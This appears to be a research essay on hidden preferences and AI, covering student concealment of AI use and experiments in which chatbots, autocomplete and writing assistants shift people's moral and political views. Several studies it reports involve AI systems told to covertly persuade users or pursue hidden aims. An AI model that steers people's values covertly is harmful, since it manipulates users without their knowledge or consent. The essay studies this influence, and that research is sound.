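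Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply to, share, linger on or otherwise engage with them. In February 2023 the researchers collected two sets of posts for each of 806 users: the first ten the algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users then went through all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

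Overall, users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political posts in the most recent ten. The algorithm's political posts were also much angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform, so a company that looked only at time spent would not have noticed that people disliked its choice of political posts.

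People often reply to posts because they object to them, and the algorithm would count those replies as interest. A newer study of the same platform, now called X, supports this explanation. It found that users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with than with content they found more palatable (reported in Stanford, 2026).

Users' stated preferences may not be entirely sincere either, since it sounds better to dislike angry politics than to enjoy it. Milli and colleagues built an alternative feed from the ten posts that each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and less political hostility than the algorithm's feed, almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Users who only wanted to look good would probably have rated those attacks low too, so this is some reason to think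 the ratings were honest.

The alternative feed drew on only about 20 posts per user, half of them chosen by the algorithm, so it cannot show what people would pick from everything on Twitter. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Those who disliked the algorithm's choices could switch on their own to a feed of the most recent posts, but the students who wanted everyone to leave TikTok could not make that happen alone.

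## Students who hide their use of AI

Students use TikTok in front of their friends, but they can have ChatGPT write an essay without anyone seeing. Many teachers forbid this, and students who admit to it risk punishment or looking lazy. Researchers have therefore tried list experiments and questions about other people to study the norm that students should do their coursework without help from AI.

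### Cheating with ChatGPT in Vietnam

Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, surveyed 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University over four days in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. Students caught cheating there failed the subject and could be expelled if they cheated again.

The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups and gave each group a list of statements. Students counted how many applied to them. All three lists included four harmless statements: they had served on the class management board, had received a top grade in some subject, intended to take summer courses, and intended to do a master's degree. One group's list also included having used ChatGPT to cheat in assignments or tests, and another's included intending to do so in the future. The control group saw only the harmless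 statements, then answered both sensitive questions directly.

| Statement | Direct | List | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had cheated with ChatGPT | 9.6% | 23.7% | 14 (0 to 28) |
| Intended to cheat with ChatGPT | 22.5% | 21.6% | −1 (−15 to 13) |

Nguyen and Goto conclude that students hide their cheating when asked directly. The evidence is weak, because the first interval only just excludes zero. When they adjusted for the students' characteristics and schools, the list estimate fell to 20.4 percent. That would leave a gap of about 11 points, which chance could explain. Even if the true gap were 14 points, a study of this size would fail to detect it about half the time.

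The list itself may also be at fault. Undercounting of the kind that affected the Russian lists would have made the estimate too low, so it cannot have created this gap. Random answers could have created it by pulling the estimate up toward 50 percent. But if only 9.6 percent had really cheated, about 35 percent of the students would have had to answer at random to produce an estimate of 23.7 percent. The same rate of random answering should have raised the estimate for intentions to about 32 percent, but that estimate was 21.6 percent. The margin of error was 14 points, so this result counts against random answering but doesn't rule it out. The usual tests found no problem with the lists. One estimate, minus 10 percent for women in their first two years, was impossible, but its margin of error was 25 points.

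Students may hide past cheating but freely admit that they plan to cheat because a university can punish only past cheating, and the invitations had come through the schools' own internal systems. However, the two list estimates are nearly the same, so the contrast comes almost entirely from the direct answers. ChatGPT was so new that fewer students may have cheated with it than intended to. If so, the direct answers could both be honest, and the list estimate of past cheating could be too high by chance.

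### A British survey and a very large American one

Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, ran a similar experiment in August 2024. The participants were British undergraduates in their second year or later, recruited through Prolific, which pays people to answer surveys anonymously. When asked directly, 8.9 percent said they had used AI tools to cheat in the past 12 months, while the list estimate was 21.9 percent. Newton's standard errors imply an interval for the gap of about 0 to 26 points, almost as wide as the Vietnamese one. Averaging the two studies gives a gap of about 13 points, with an interval of 4 to 23, so chance alone is unlikely to explain both results.

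But the direct question in Britain had a third option that the list lacked, "I used them, but I don't know if it was cheating," and 9.4 percent of students chose it. If all of them would have counted the list's statement about cheating as true, the direct figure becomes 18.3 percent and the gap shrinks to less than 4 points. Much of the apparent concealment could therefore be doubt about what counts as cheating.

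Newton's pilot also shows that people can easily misread a list. As an attention check, Newton asked participants how many of six statements were true. Only the fifth was true ("I am a living human being"), so the right answer was 1, but many people entered 5, its position in the list. Newton then added an example and labeled the statements with letters.

In May 2026 Igor Chirikov and colleagues published a much larger study in *Science*, using answers from more than 95,000 students at 20 American research universities. Kapoor, writing for UC Berkeley, reports that an indirect method was used to estimate that at least 9 percent of the students who used AI had cheated. The estimate was 26 percent for daily users and 7 percent for monthly users. Chirikov calls the numbers conservative because they include only students who recognized that what they did was not allowed.

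The question was also worded narrowly. In Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (2026), Chan and Brownell point out that it asked only about submitting AI-generated content as one's own work. A biology student who got the answers to a multiple-choice test from a chatbot could honestly say no. Chan and Brownell also object that the data, from spring 2024, were two years old when published.

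The Vietnamese figures are a year older still and are weak evidence of how many students cheat now. In a spring 2026 survey at one American university, 84 percent of students reported using generative AI at least weekly, according to the blog post *Research paper* (levon003, 2026).

### Asking students about their peers

In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own and their peers' use of AI. About 60 percent said they used it themselves, but the figure for their peers was about 90 percent. Imas adds in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that students most often reported using AI themselves on zero to one day a week, while the median answer for others was four to five days.

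Researchers ask such questions because people who won't admit to something may still reveal how common it is when they describe others. The respondents and their peers belong to the same population, so the two figures should estimate the same thing, according to a University of Chicago article on the study. Ling and colleagues think the error comes mainly from the students' reports about themselves. They showed the result to another 98 undergraduates and asked what might explain it. Most explanations involved shame, such as not wanting to seem lazy or unable to do the work. Imas puts the true figure at about 90 percent, partly because he sees ChatGPT open on laptops when he walks to the back of his classroom.

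The students see those laptops too, which may lead them to overestimate how many of their peers use AI. According to The Hechinger Report, the researchers themselves offer this as an alternative explanation. One of the 98 students suggested that a small group of heavy users leads others to assume that most students rely on AI.

The two percentages cannot show who is right. If *t* is the true share of users, *h* the share of users who admit it, and *e* the error in guesses about peers, then

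*t* × *h* = 60%

*t* + *e* = 90%

With three unknowns and two equations, very different campuses fit equally well.

| True share who use AI | Users who deny it | Overestimate of peers' use |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | One in three | None |
| 75% | One in five | 15 points |
| 60% | None | 30 points |

The psychologists who studied drinking at Princeton interpreted a similar gap the other way, as students misjudging their peers. The gap alone doesn't show which interpretation is right. Ordinary errors in guessing proportions don't explain the gap either, because they pull guesses toward the middle and would not raise one from 60 percent to 90.

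The two figures may also conflict less than they seem to. According to The Hechinger Report, 90 percent of the students believed that the average student on campus uses AI. If they were answering a yes-or-no question, both figures could be accurate. On a campus where 60 percent of students use AI, the typical student does use it, and everyone who knows this should say yes. This would not explain the answers about days per week. But for those answers, Imas compares the most common answer about oneself with the median answer about others, and these two measures can differ even within a single set of answers.

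Other researchers have already begun to treat the question as settled. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of AI in the workplace, cites a gap between self-reports and reports about others as reflecting "a significant social desirability bias."

### Records, privacy and a control question

Imas says only records of students' computer use could show how many of them really use AI. If such records showed that 60 percent of the Chicago students used AI, the guesses about peers were too high. If they showed 90 percent, a third of the users had denied it. Researchers would need students' permission to see these records, and the students who agreed might be the least ashamed of using AI.

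Some evidence of AI use does not depend on students admitting to it. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3.2 million interactions with an online mathematics program. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. In a separate set of placement tests, the time spent on word problems fell by 12 percent relative to graph problems in unsupervised tests but did not fall in supervised ones.

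This is strong evidence that students use AI on such problems, but it doesn't show how many do. A small group finishing almost instantly could lower the average as much as a large group saving a little time each.

Researchers could also randomly assign students to answer by secret ballot or under their names, as Braghieri did with campus politics. But even if both groups reported the same amount of AI use, students might still be unwilling to admit it to themselves, which Imas thinks is part of the problem. A list experiment about using AI, rather than cheating with it, would have the same limit. Bazer (2025), in *Unveiling the Use of AI Tools for Written Assignments among Students*, registered two such experiments with 600 students in the Philippines, but a sample that small could reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points or more.

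A control question might be easier. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at Middlebury College, asked students to estimate what share of their peers used AI for schoolwork and what share for leisure. Asking for a share avoids the ambiguity of a yes-or-no question about the average student. Few students would be ashamed of leisure use, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe. If they also attributed far more leisure use to their peers than they reported themselves, shame would be a poor explanation for the same gap in schoolwork.

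### Breaking a rule and rejecting it

Suppose the higher figures are right, and 24 percent of the Vietnamese students had cheated with ChatGPT. It would not follow that 24 percent privately reject the norm against it. The list measured behavior, and people often break rules they believe in. A student may think that essays should be a student's own work, panic the night before a deadline, have ChatGPT write one, and feel bad about it. (The Chicago figures are even further from showing rejection, because using AI for coursework is not always against the rules.)

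Asking about "cheating" may even miss some students who reject the rule. A student who thinks a ban on AI is silly might not regard breaking it as cheating, and so might not include the statement in their count. Some comments that Newton collected show how loosely the word fits what students do. A student with dyslexia had used AI to turn research notes into first drafts, after failing to get enough support from lecturers. "By technicality, it's cheating," the student wrote, while insisting on the value of "the actual learning." This student seems to accept the rule's purpose but want an exception. Another had ChatGPT write an essay plan and did not consider it cheating at all.

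Students' reasons for hiding their AI use provide a little more evidence about whether they accept the rule. A student who hides it only for fear of expulsion may have no respect for the rule, while one who is ashamed even in private probably accepts at least part of it. If Ling and colleagues are right that shame explains the gap they found, the hidden users may include many who believe students should do their own work.

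Obeying a rule against using AI does not show that students accept it. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* reports on an Edinburgh Napier University survey in which 67 percent of students who used AI for their degree said they would not use it on an assessment if told not to. They may agree with such instructions or only fear the consequences of ignoring them.

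As with TikTok, people can want a restriction for everyone while acting against it themselves. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, studied parents' demand for unrestricted AI tools for their teenagers' education. They found that social pressure drove demand even though support for restrictions was widespread. When parents learned about possible harms, they became more supportive of banning AI in schools, but their demand for AI tools for their own children did not change. A student could likewise use AI to keep up with classmates and still vote for a ban that applied to all of them.

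To tell whether students reject a norm or only break it, researchers need to ask them privately what they think of the norm itself. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) came close to doing this. Its survey avoided the word "cheating" and asked students how ethical they thought their own use of AI was. Students who call their use unethical probably accept some norm against it, but those who call it ethical may either reject the norm or believe they have followed it.

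A more direct question would be, "If you could decide for everyone on your course, including yourself, would you forbid submitting essays written by AI?" The question should name a particular use, because students might support a ban on AI-written essays but oppose one on AI-written plans. If students are afraid to answer honestly, researchers could measure the opinion with a list experiment.

Researchers would still have to find out whether the students who break the rule are the ones who reject it. Suppose one list shows that 24 percent have broken the rule and another shows that 30 percent oppose it. Because the lists give only totals, all of the rule-breakers might oppose the rule, or none of them might. To estimate how many students break the rule while believing in it, a third list could include the statement "I have submitted an essay written by AI, and I think this should be forbidden."

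## Chatbots and moral views: what experiments on AI influence have measured

Students who hide their use of AI know that they used it, but people may be less aware that a conversation with a chatbot has changed what they think is right. In several recent experiments, researchers asked people for their moral or political views before and after contact with an AI system. Because the researchers controlled which system each person used, they can usually be more confident that the AI caused a change than Prentice and Miller could be about why the Princeton men grew more comfortable with drinking. They have much less evidence on whether people would stand by a new view if they knew how they came to hold it.

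### Moral judgments two weeks after a chat

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong to rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). One act was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without saying so. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated all eight a third time 14 to 16 days later.

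| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the judgment more lenient | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Make the judgment stricter | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| None (unrelated chat) | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The chatbot moved people's ratings in both directions, but always toward the middle of the scale, which makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers had told it to argue for leniency when someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Extreme ratings tend to move toward the average when people repeat them, because some were extreme only by chance (regression to the mean). Thinking about the act for five minutes might also soften a strong first reaction, even without a chatbot leading the discussion. The unrelated chats do not control for the effect of this thinking, because nobody discussed the act in them.

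To check for regression, Teng and colleagues divided the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Right after the chats, only the ratings the chatbot had targeted had moved, so regression probably does not explain the immediate effect. But over the next two weeks, control ratings that had started above 5 also fell, while the targeted ones held steady. The researchers take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. However, the difference between the two also narrowed, and their check does not compare the total change from the first rating to the third. For leniency at least, the study is weaker evidence of a two-week effect than its title suggests.

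Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because they rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since people can like a chatbot while knowing that it is trying to persuade them. The researchers did not tell participants what the chatbot had been trying to do and then ask for their judgments again.

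Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem of regression by randomizing the direction of influence. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. One argued from deontology, which judges acts by moral rules, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges them by how much overall well-being they produce. The 124 participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks later, they judged them alone again.

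The researchers scored the answers with a method called process dissociation, which measures the two moral inclinations separately. Let *h* be the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the harm would bring about the best overall result, and *k* the share they reject when it would not. Then

Utilitarian inclination: *U* = *k* − *h*

Deontological inclination: *D* = *h* / (1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects 90 percent of the pointless harms and 50 percent of the beneficial ones scores 0.4 on *U* and about 0.83 on *D*. This person cares about consequences but usually follows the rule against harm when consequences do not determine their answer.

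Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The study had no control group without a chatbot. But each chatbot raised the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged, so practice with the dilemmas is unlikely to explain the results.

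Lyu and colleagues infer that participants had internalized the principles and were not just complying. The two-week delay supports this inference because participants had been away from the chatbot, whereas the Princeton men were still living among the students they wanted to fit in with. But participants were judging the same 20 dilemmas for the same researchers, and some may have remembered their earlier answers and wanted to be consistent. In a second experiment, the chatbots also affected how people evaluated social and political policies, which suggests that their influence extended beyond the dilemmas. During the three rounds of the first experiment, participants were not told what the chatbot was designed to do and then asked whether they still agreed with it.

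### A shift that faded within minutes

A chatbot can also affect people's values when nobody has told it to persuade them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from people seeking advice. Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, a person was deciding whether to take a better job in another city when their partner liked the city they lived in.

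After writing advice on each dilemma, participants read short descriptions of people with various values and rated from 1 to 6 how similar each person was to themselves. The researchers calculated how much weight participants gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and concern for others.

Before giving advice on the second dilemma, 150 of the participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or advocating any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations. Compared with these readers, the people who talked to a chatbot moved toward personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points, depending on the model. They rated values such as success and status higher, but rated concern for others only slightly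 lower.

All participants responded to the third dilemma without AI. Differences from the control group were then between −0.06 and 0.08 points. The reported significance tests imply a margin of error of about 0.26 points for each model, so a small effect could have persisted. About a third of the convergence came from the control group also shifting toward personal concerns.

The control group also read AI-written text, so the experiment measures the effect of conversing with an AI compared with reading text written by an AI. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, and the extra time spent on the dilemma could explain some of the shift. At the end, Rahman and colleagues told participants that the study was about changes in values, but they did not measure the values again afterwards.

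Teng and Lyu and their colleagues asked people again about the same cases they had discussed, while Rahman and colleagues asked about general values after a new dilemma. People may remember their verdict on a particular case long after the conversation has stopped affecting how they think about other cases, so it is too early to conclude that deliberate persuasion lasts and unintended influence fades.

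Some people also move away from a chatbot's position. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans about defense spending before and right after they talked with a chatbot. The control group's chatbot was neutral, while the others presented the same facts in a way that favored either higher or lower spending. Among the 336 people who finished, average preferences moved in the intended direction. But a third of conservatives strengthened their original preference after talking with the chatbot that favored cuts, as did over half of liberals with the one that favored increases. Another 178 people dropped out or didn't complete the conversation, and some of them may have disliked what they were hearing. At the end, participants were told only that the study concerned how people respond to the actions of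 others, so the study did not test whether they would keep their new preferences after learning that the chatbot was slanted.

### Suggestions while writing, and warnings about them

Writing assistants can influence people without conversation, by offering to finish their sentences. Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two experiments on such tools in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote unaided, and others saw suggestions from a model that the researchers had biased toward one answer. Afterward, people who had seen the suggestions were almost half a point closer to the model's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who had not, and even people who accepted none of the suggestions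 moved toward it.

About three-quarters of participants with AI support called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. People who find an argument convincing are likely to call it reasonable, so this does not quite show that participants failed to notice the influence. But Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that they also tended not to notice that their thinking had changed.

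Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, offer an explanation. They asked 19 people to write about the effects of social media with an opinionated assistant, then replayed each person's session in an interview. Suggestions typically appeared after a two-second pause, often before the writers had worked out what they wanted to say. The writers spent much of their effort judging these suggestions and building on the ideas in them. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the text. In records of 1,291 writing sessions, topics the assistant had raised were more likely to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text writers had accepted directly.

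In the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, people's attitudes shifted even when they were warned that the AI was biased. Scientific American quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that they gave the warnings both before and after people wrote. Science News compares the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Such a notice would give a writer little reason to doubt an argument about the Constitution.

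More pointed warnings may work better. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about economic policy. Some first read that its training data favored the party they opposed, and ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings also made people less likely to copy an AI's mistakes, though its tasks involved classification, not values. But people who dismiss an argument because it seems to come from the other party may not have thought about it more carefully than people who accept it without a warning.

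### Lasting, unnoticed and unendorsed shifts

These experiments measured how long a shift in moral views lasted or whether people noticed it. Neither measure shows whether people would stand by the new view once they knew how it arose.

Suppose a woman discusses white lies with a chatbot and comes to see them as more wrong. If she still holds this view a month later, the shift has lasted. If she does not realize that the conversation changed her mind, the shift is unnoticed. If she learns that a company had instructed the chatbot to argue for a strict view, and she no longer trusts her new opinion, the shift is unendorsed.

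Any of these can happen without the others. She might remember the conversation well, feel grateful for it and keep the view for life. She might never notice the influence but, on hearing about it, decide that the arguments were sound. Or she might realize that evening that the chatbot had talked her into something, and go back to her old opinion. How long a view lasts is a particularly poor guide to whether someone endorses it. People can keep a view because they have thought it over and still agree, or because nothing has prompted them to reconsider it.

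| Study | People | Comparison | Shift right after | Later | Asked again once told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | 53 | Unrelated chats | 0.5 points toward leniency, 1.3 toward strictness (1–9 scale) | Still present after two weeks, though regression is not fully ruled out | No |
| Lyu and colleagues | 124 | A chatbot with the opposite principles | 0.90 and 0.98 standard deviations | 0.53 and 0.73 after two weeks | Not in its three rounds |
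| Rahman and colleagues | 200 | Fixed AI text | 0.31 to 0.43 points (1–6 scale) | Near zero by the next task | No |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Over 2,500 | Unaided writing | Almost 0.5 points (1–5 scale) | No later result reported in the press accounts | In part, by a warning after writing |

Warning people after they had written was the closest these experiments came to testing endorsement. People heard that the assistant had been biased, but their attitudes were still closer to its position. Some may have reconsidered its arguments and found them good. Others may not have connected the warning with their own opinion, since people can know that an assistant was biased without realizing that it changed their minds.

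Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask a chatbot for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some groups, the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as encouraging people to invest more even when the risk was high. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers told them about the hidden aims only after the second rating. The researchers did not then collect a third rating, which would have shown how many people gave up their new belief after learning of the hidden aims.

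### Text that people approve but did not write

AI can also change what people appear to think without changing their private attitudes. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in Britain. In the main one, 1,501 writers each gave their opinion on three political proposals, first as a rating, then in bullet points and then in a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT used the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph to write a new paragraph, which the writers could edit until they felt it reflected their opinion. They made changes in only 23 percent of cases. In 63 percent, they preferred the AI version to their own for explaining what they thought.

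Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. On scales from 0 to 100, these readers judged writers to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when they wrote with AI than when they wrote alone. Writers also seemed more hopeful and less angry with AI. The research included 2,939 writers, but readers rated texts only from the main experiment and one of the two follow-ups with writers.

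Most writers did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. To test whether they accepted such text only because they were unaware of this effect, the researchers repeated the task with 669 new writers and warned some that AI tends to have it. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI text or preferred it to their own. This comes fairly close to asking people whether they stand by something once they know how it arose, but the writers were judging a piece of text, not a new opinion. The warning was also general, so it did not show writers how readers would see a particular paragraph.

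Braghieri's students adjusted the political views they reported because other students might see their answers. Writers who use AI can misrepresent themselves without that pressure, and such misrepresentation is not preference falsification. A researcher who compared these writers' AI-assisted posts with their private survey answers might wrongly conclude that they were exaggerating to please their friends.

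However, Röttger and colleagues measured distortion by comparing the impression readers got from the AI-assisted paragraph with the one they got from the writer's own. Either impression could be wrong about what the writer thinks. In just over half of the cases where writers preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better. Confident AI prose may well represent someone with firm views better than their own hesitant writing does. AI raised apparent confidence by 18 points for writers whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident, but by less than 3 for those who already seemed confident. Comparing readers' impressions with the ratings writers gave at the start would help show which paragraph was more accurate.

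If AI does exaggerate people's opinions, its widespread use could lead readers to overestimate how extreme and certain their fellow citizens are, even if nobody had hidden a view or lied about one. Some readers might then change their own views. In another of the experiments, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' positions an average of 1.4 points further than human ones did, on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference was about twice as large where AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and not significant where it had changed little.

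The researchers roughly halved the exaggeration of writers' positions by generating several drafts and choosing the one that a trained model predicted would be most faithful. But writers then preferred the AI text to their own only 49 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent without this step. Writers had also liked how clear and confident the AI text made them seem, and the more faithful drafts weakened this effect. A company that wants people to use its writing assistant therefore has some reason not to fix the exaggeration.

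### Regret in conversations with Claude

Outside experiments, users sometimes say unprompted that they regret following an AI's advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from December 12 to 19, 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. One model filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests. Another rated the rest for three risks: that Claude would distort the user's picture of reality, that the user would leave moral judgments to it, and that the user would leave important personal decisions or actions to it. If a risk was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as the user acting on a false belief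 or expressing regret ("it wasn't me," "I should have listened to my own intuition").

| Harm with signs that it had happened | Share of conversations | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 0.048% | 720 |
| Actions against the user's own values | 0.018% | 270 |
| Moral judgments that were not the user's own | None detected | 0 |

People had acted against their own values in about one conversation in 5,500, and most expressions of regret came from this group. Many had sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and then felt that the words were not theirs. Most people with distorted beliefs expressed no regret and kept those beliefs.

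The last row bears most directly on AI-shaped values, but some users may have adopted moral views they would later reject without the study detecting it. Sharma and colleagues note that their method can detect such a case only if the user recognizes the harm and says so in the same conversation. It would miss a man who sincerely adopts Claude's verdict that his sister is toxic, even if he changes his mind a month later, unless he tells Claude in that conversation. The researchers examined 7,883 conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind, in which users commonly asked questions such as "am I wrong" and rarely disputed the answer. Nobody asked these users afterward whether they still agreed with what they had accepted.

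The researchers also analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms got a thumbs up more often than average. In this sample the models did find signs that some users had adopted moral judgments that were not their own, and those conversations got a thumbs up less often than average. People may therefore like having a chatbot settle a moral question for them and only later, if at all, wish it had not. But the comparison does not follow the same people over time, and the models identified these cases partly by users' expressions of regret, so low ratings are unsurprising.

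The counts are also approximate. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but on a scale of only four levels. Transcripts may also be a poor guide to changes in belief. Shen and colleagues ran their own conversations through four existing automated methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, and the results did not correlate with how much people's beliefs had changed.

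Regret can be hard to interpret because it may depend on how things turned out. Someone who sends an AI-drafted message to a former partner and gets blocked may say that it did not sound like them, but they might have happily called it their own if the partner had replied warmly.

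## How one could test whether people endorse AI-shaped values

Regret is a poor test of endorsement, because people seldom reconsider a value until something goes wrong. To test whether people endorse an AI-shaped value, researchers would therefore have to control who can hear participants' answers, what participants know about the value's origin, and whether they are choosing for themselves or for everyone.

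### Three ways a value can be unendorsed

Suppose students at a university often talk about food with an AI assistant, which argues that it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat. Soon many students say the same.

One student may state the rule at dinner without believing in it. Another may believe in it but drop it on learning that a company had instructed the AI assistant to argue for it. A third may follow the rule, or even believe in it, and still wish everyone would give it up. Similarly, wedding guests can sincerely think it rude to arrive without a present and still wish the custom would end.

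| How the value is unendorsed | Method | Sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed but not held | Compare public answers with secret ballots or a list experiment | Fewer people agree in private than in public |
| Held, but given up on learning where it came from | Tell a random half about the assistant's influence, then ask again in private | Agreement falls in that half |
| Held or followed, though people would prefer that everyone change | Ask for a price to change alone and a price for everyone to change | People want payment to change alone but would pay for everyone to change |

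Each method can miss what the others detect, so a study would need all three.

A person can still endorse a value even if they didn't notice the assistant's influence on it. Colburn (2011) points out in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that people probably form most of their preferences unconsciously, and that nobody thinks hunger threatens our autonomy by making us want food.

### A study of one statement

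This proposed design borrows from published studies. Teng and colleagues compared persuasive chats with unrelated ones and questioned people again two weeks later. Braghieri randomized whether students expected an audience. In Riyadh, Bursztyn and colleagues paid for accurate guesses and offered husbands a costly choice. The study of TikTok and Instagram measured how much money users thought leaving the platforms was worth, both individually and together.

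Researchers would recruit students from the enrollment lists of several universities and bring them to a room on campus. The study would concern one statement: "It is wrong to eat meat from factory farms." Most students, chosen at random, would talk for ten minutes with an assistant that argues for the statement. The rest would talk with the same assistant about travel. The researchers would not ask for opinions beforehand, because random assignment already makes the two groups comparable and a first survey would reveal the individual opinions that a list experiment is supposed to hide.

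The students would then say whether they agree, in one of three ways. Some would answer under their names, knowing that the others in the room would see their answers. Some would fill in a paper ballot marked only with a code and drop it in a box. The rest would answer a list experiment.

Everyone would also guess what share of students agreed on the secret ballot, and would earn more for a more accurate guess. Comparing the guesses with the ballots would reveal any pluralistic ignorance. A control question, such as how many students sleep with the window open, would show how much of any error comes from a general difficulty in estimating proportions.

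Next, half of the students who had talked about meat and used the secret ballot would learn that the researchers had instructed the assistant to persuade them, and how far it had moved other students on average. Both halves would then vote again. The uninformed half is included because being asked twice may change some answers by itself.

For the costly choice, each student would privately pick between a $10 voucher for a chicken dish and an $8 voucher for a bean dish. Some students prefer beans anyway, but random assignment should spread them evenly across the groups. This choice is useful because a student's rating may change without affecting much else. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, the chatbot changed how immoral people thought an act was, but two weeks later it had no overall effect on how severely they wanted to punish the wrongdoer.

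The researchers would also plan a free dinner for tables of eight, meatless by default. Each student would name the smallest payment they would accept to be the only one at the table eating chicken. They would then say how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for the whole table to have chicken. One table at each university would get the dinner, on terms that depend on its answers. A student who needs $12 to be the only one eating chicken, but would pay $4 for everyone to have it, is following a rule she would like the group to drop.

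She may only be craving chicken, though. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish short-term wants from practical goals, identity and values, which can conflict. The researchers should therefore also ask whether students would prefer a university where most people thought eating such meat was wrong.

Two months later, the researchers would repeat the statement in a survey that looked unrelated and add a new case, such as eggs from caged hens. Teng and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's conformity to one another typically faded within about three days, so a shift that lasted two months would reflect more than a brief wish to fit in. At the end, the researchers would tell all the students what the assistant had been doing and ask them once more. For this to be ethical, students would need to agree at the start to learn part of the study's purpose only later.

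### How many students it would take

The list experiment is the expensive part. The researchers want to compare its estimate with the share who agree under their own names, which involves three groups: the short list, the long list and the public question. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point gap at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 + 1.00 + 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 1,570

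The first bracket contains the standard values for the significance level and the power. The second is the sum of the variances of the answers in the three groups. The short list's variance of 0.75 is the average from past studies. Adding a fifth statement raises the variance by 0.25 if half of the students agree with it and their agreement is unrelated to their answers on the other items. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is at most 0.25.

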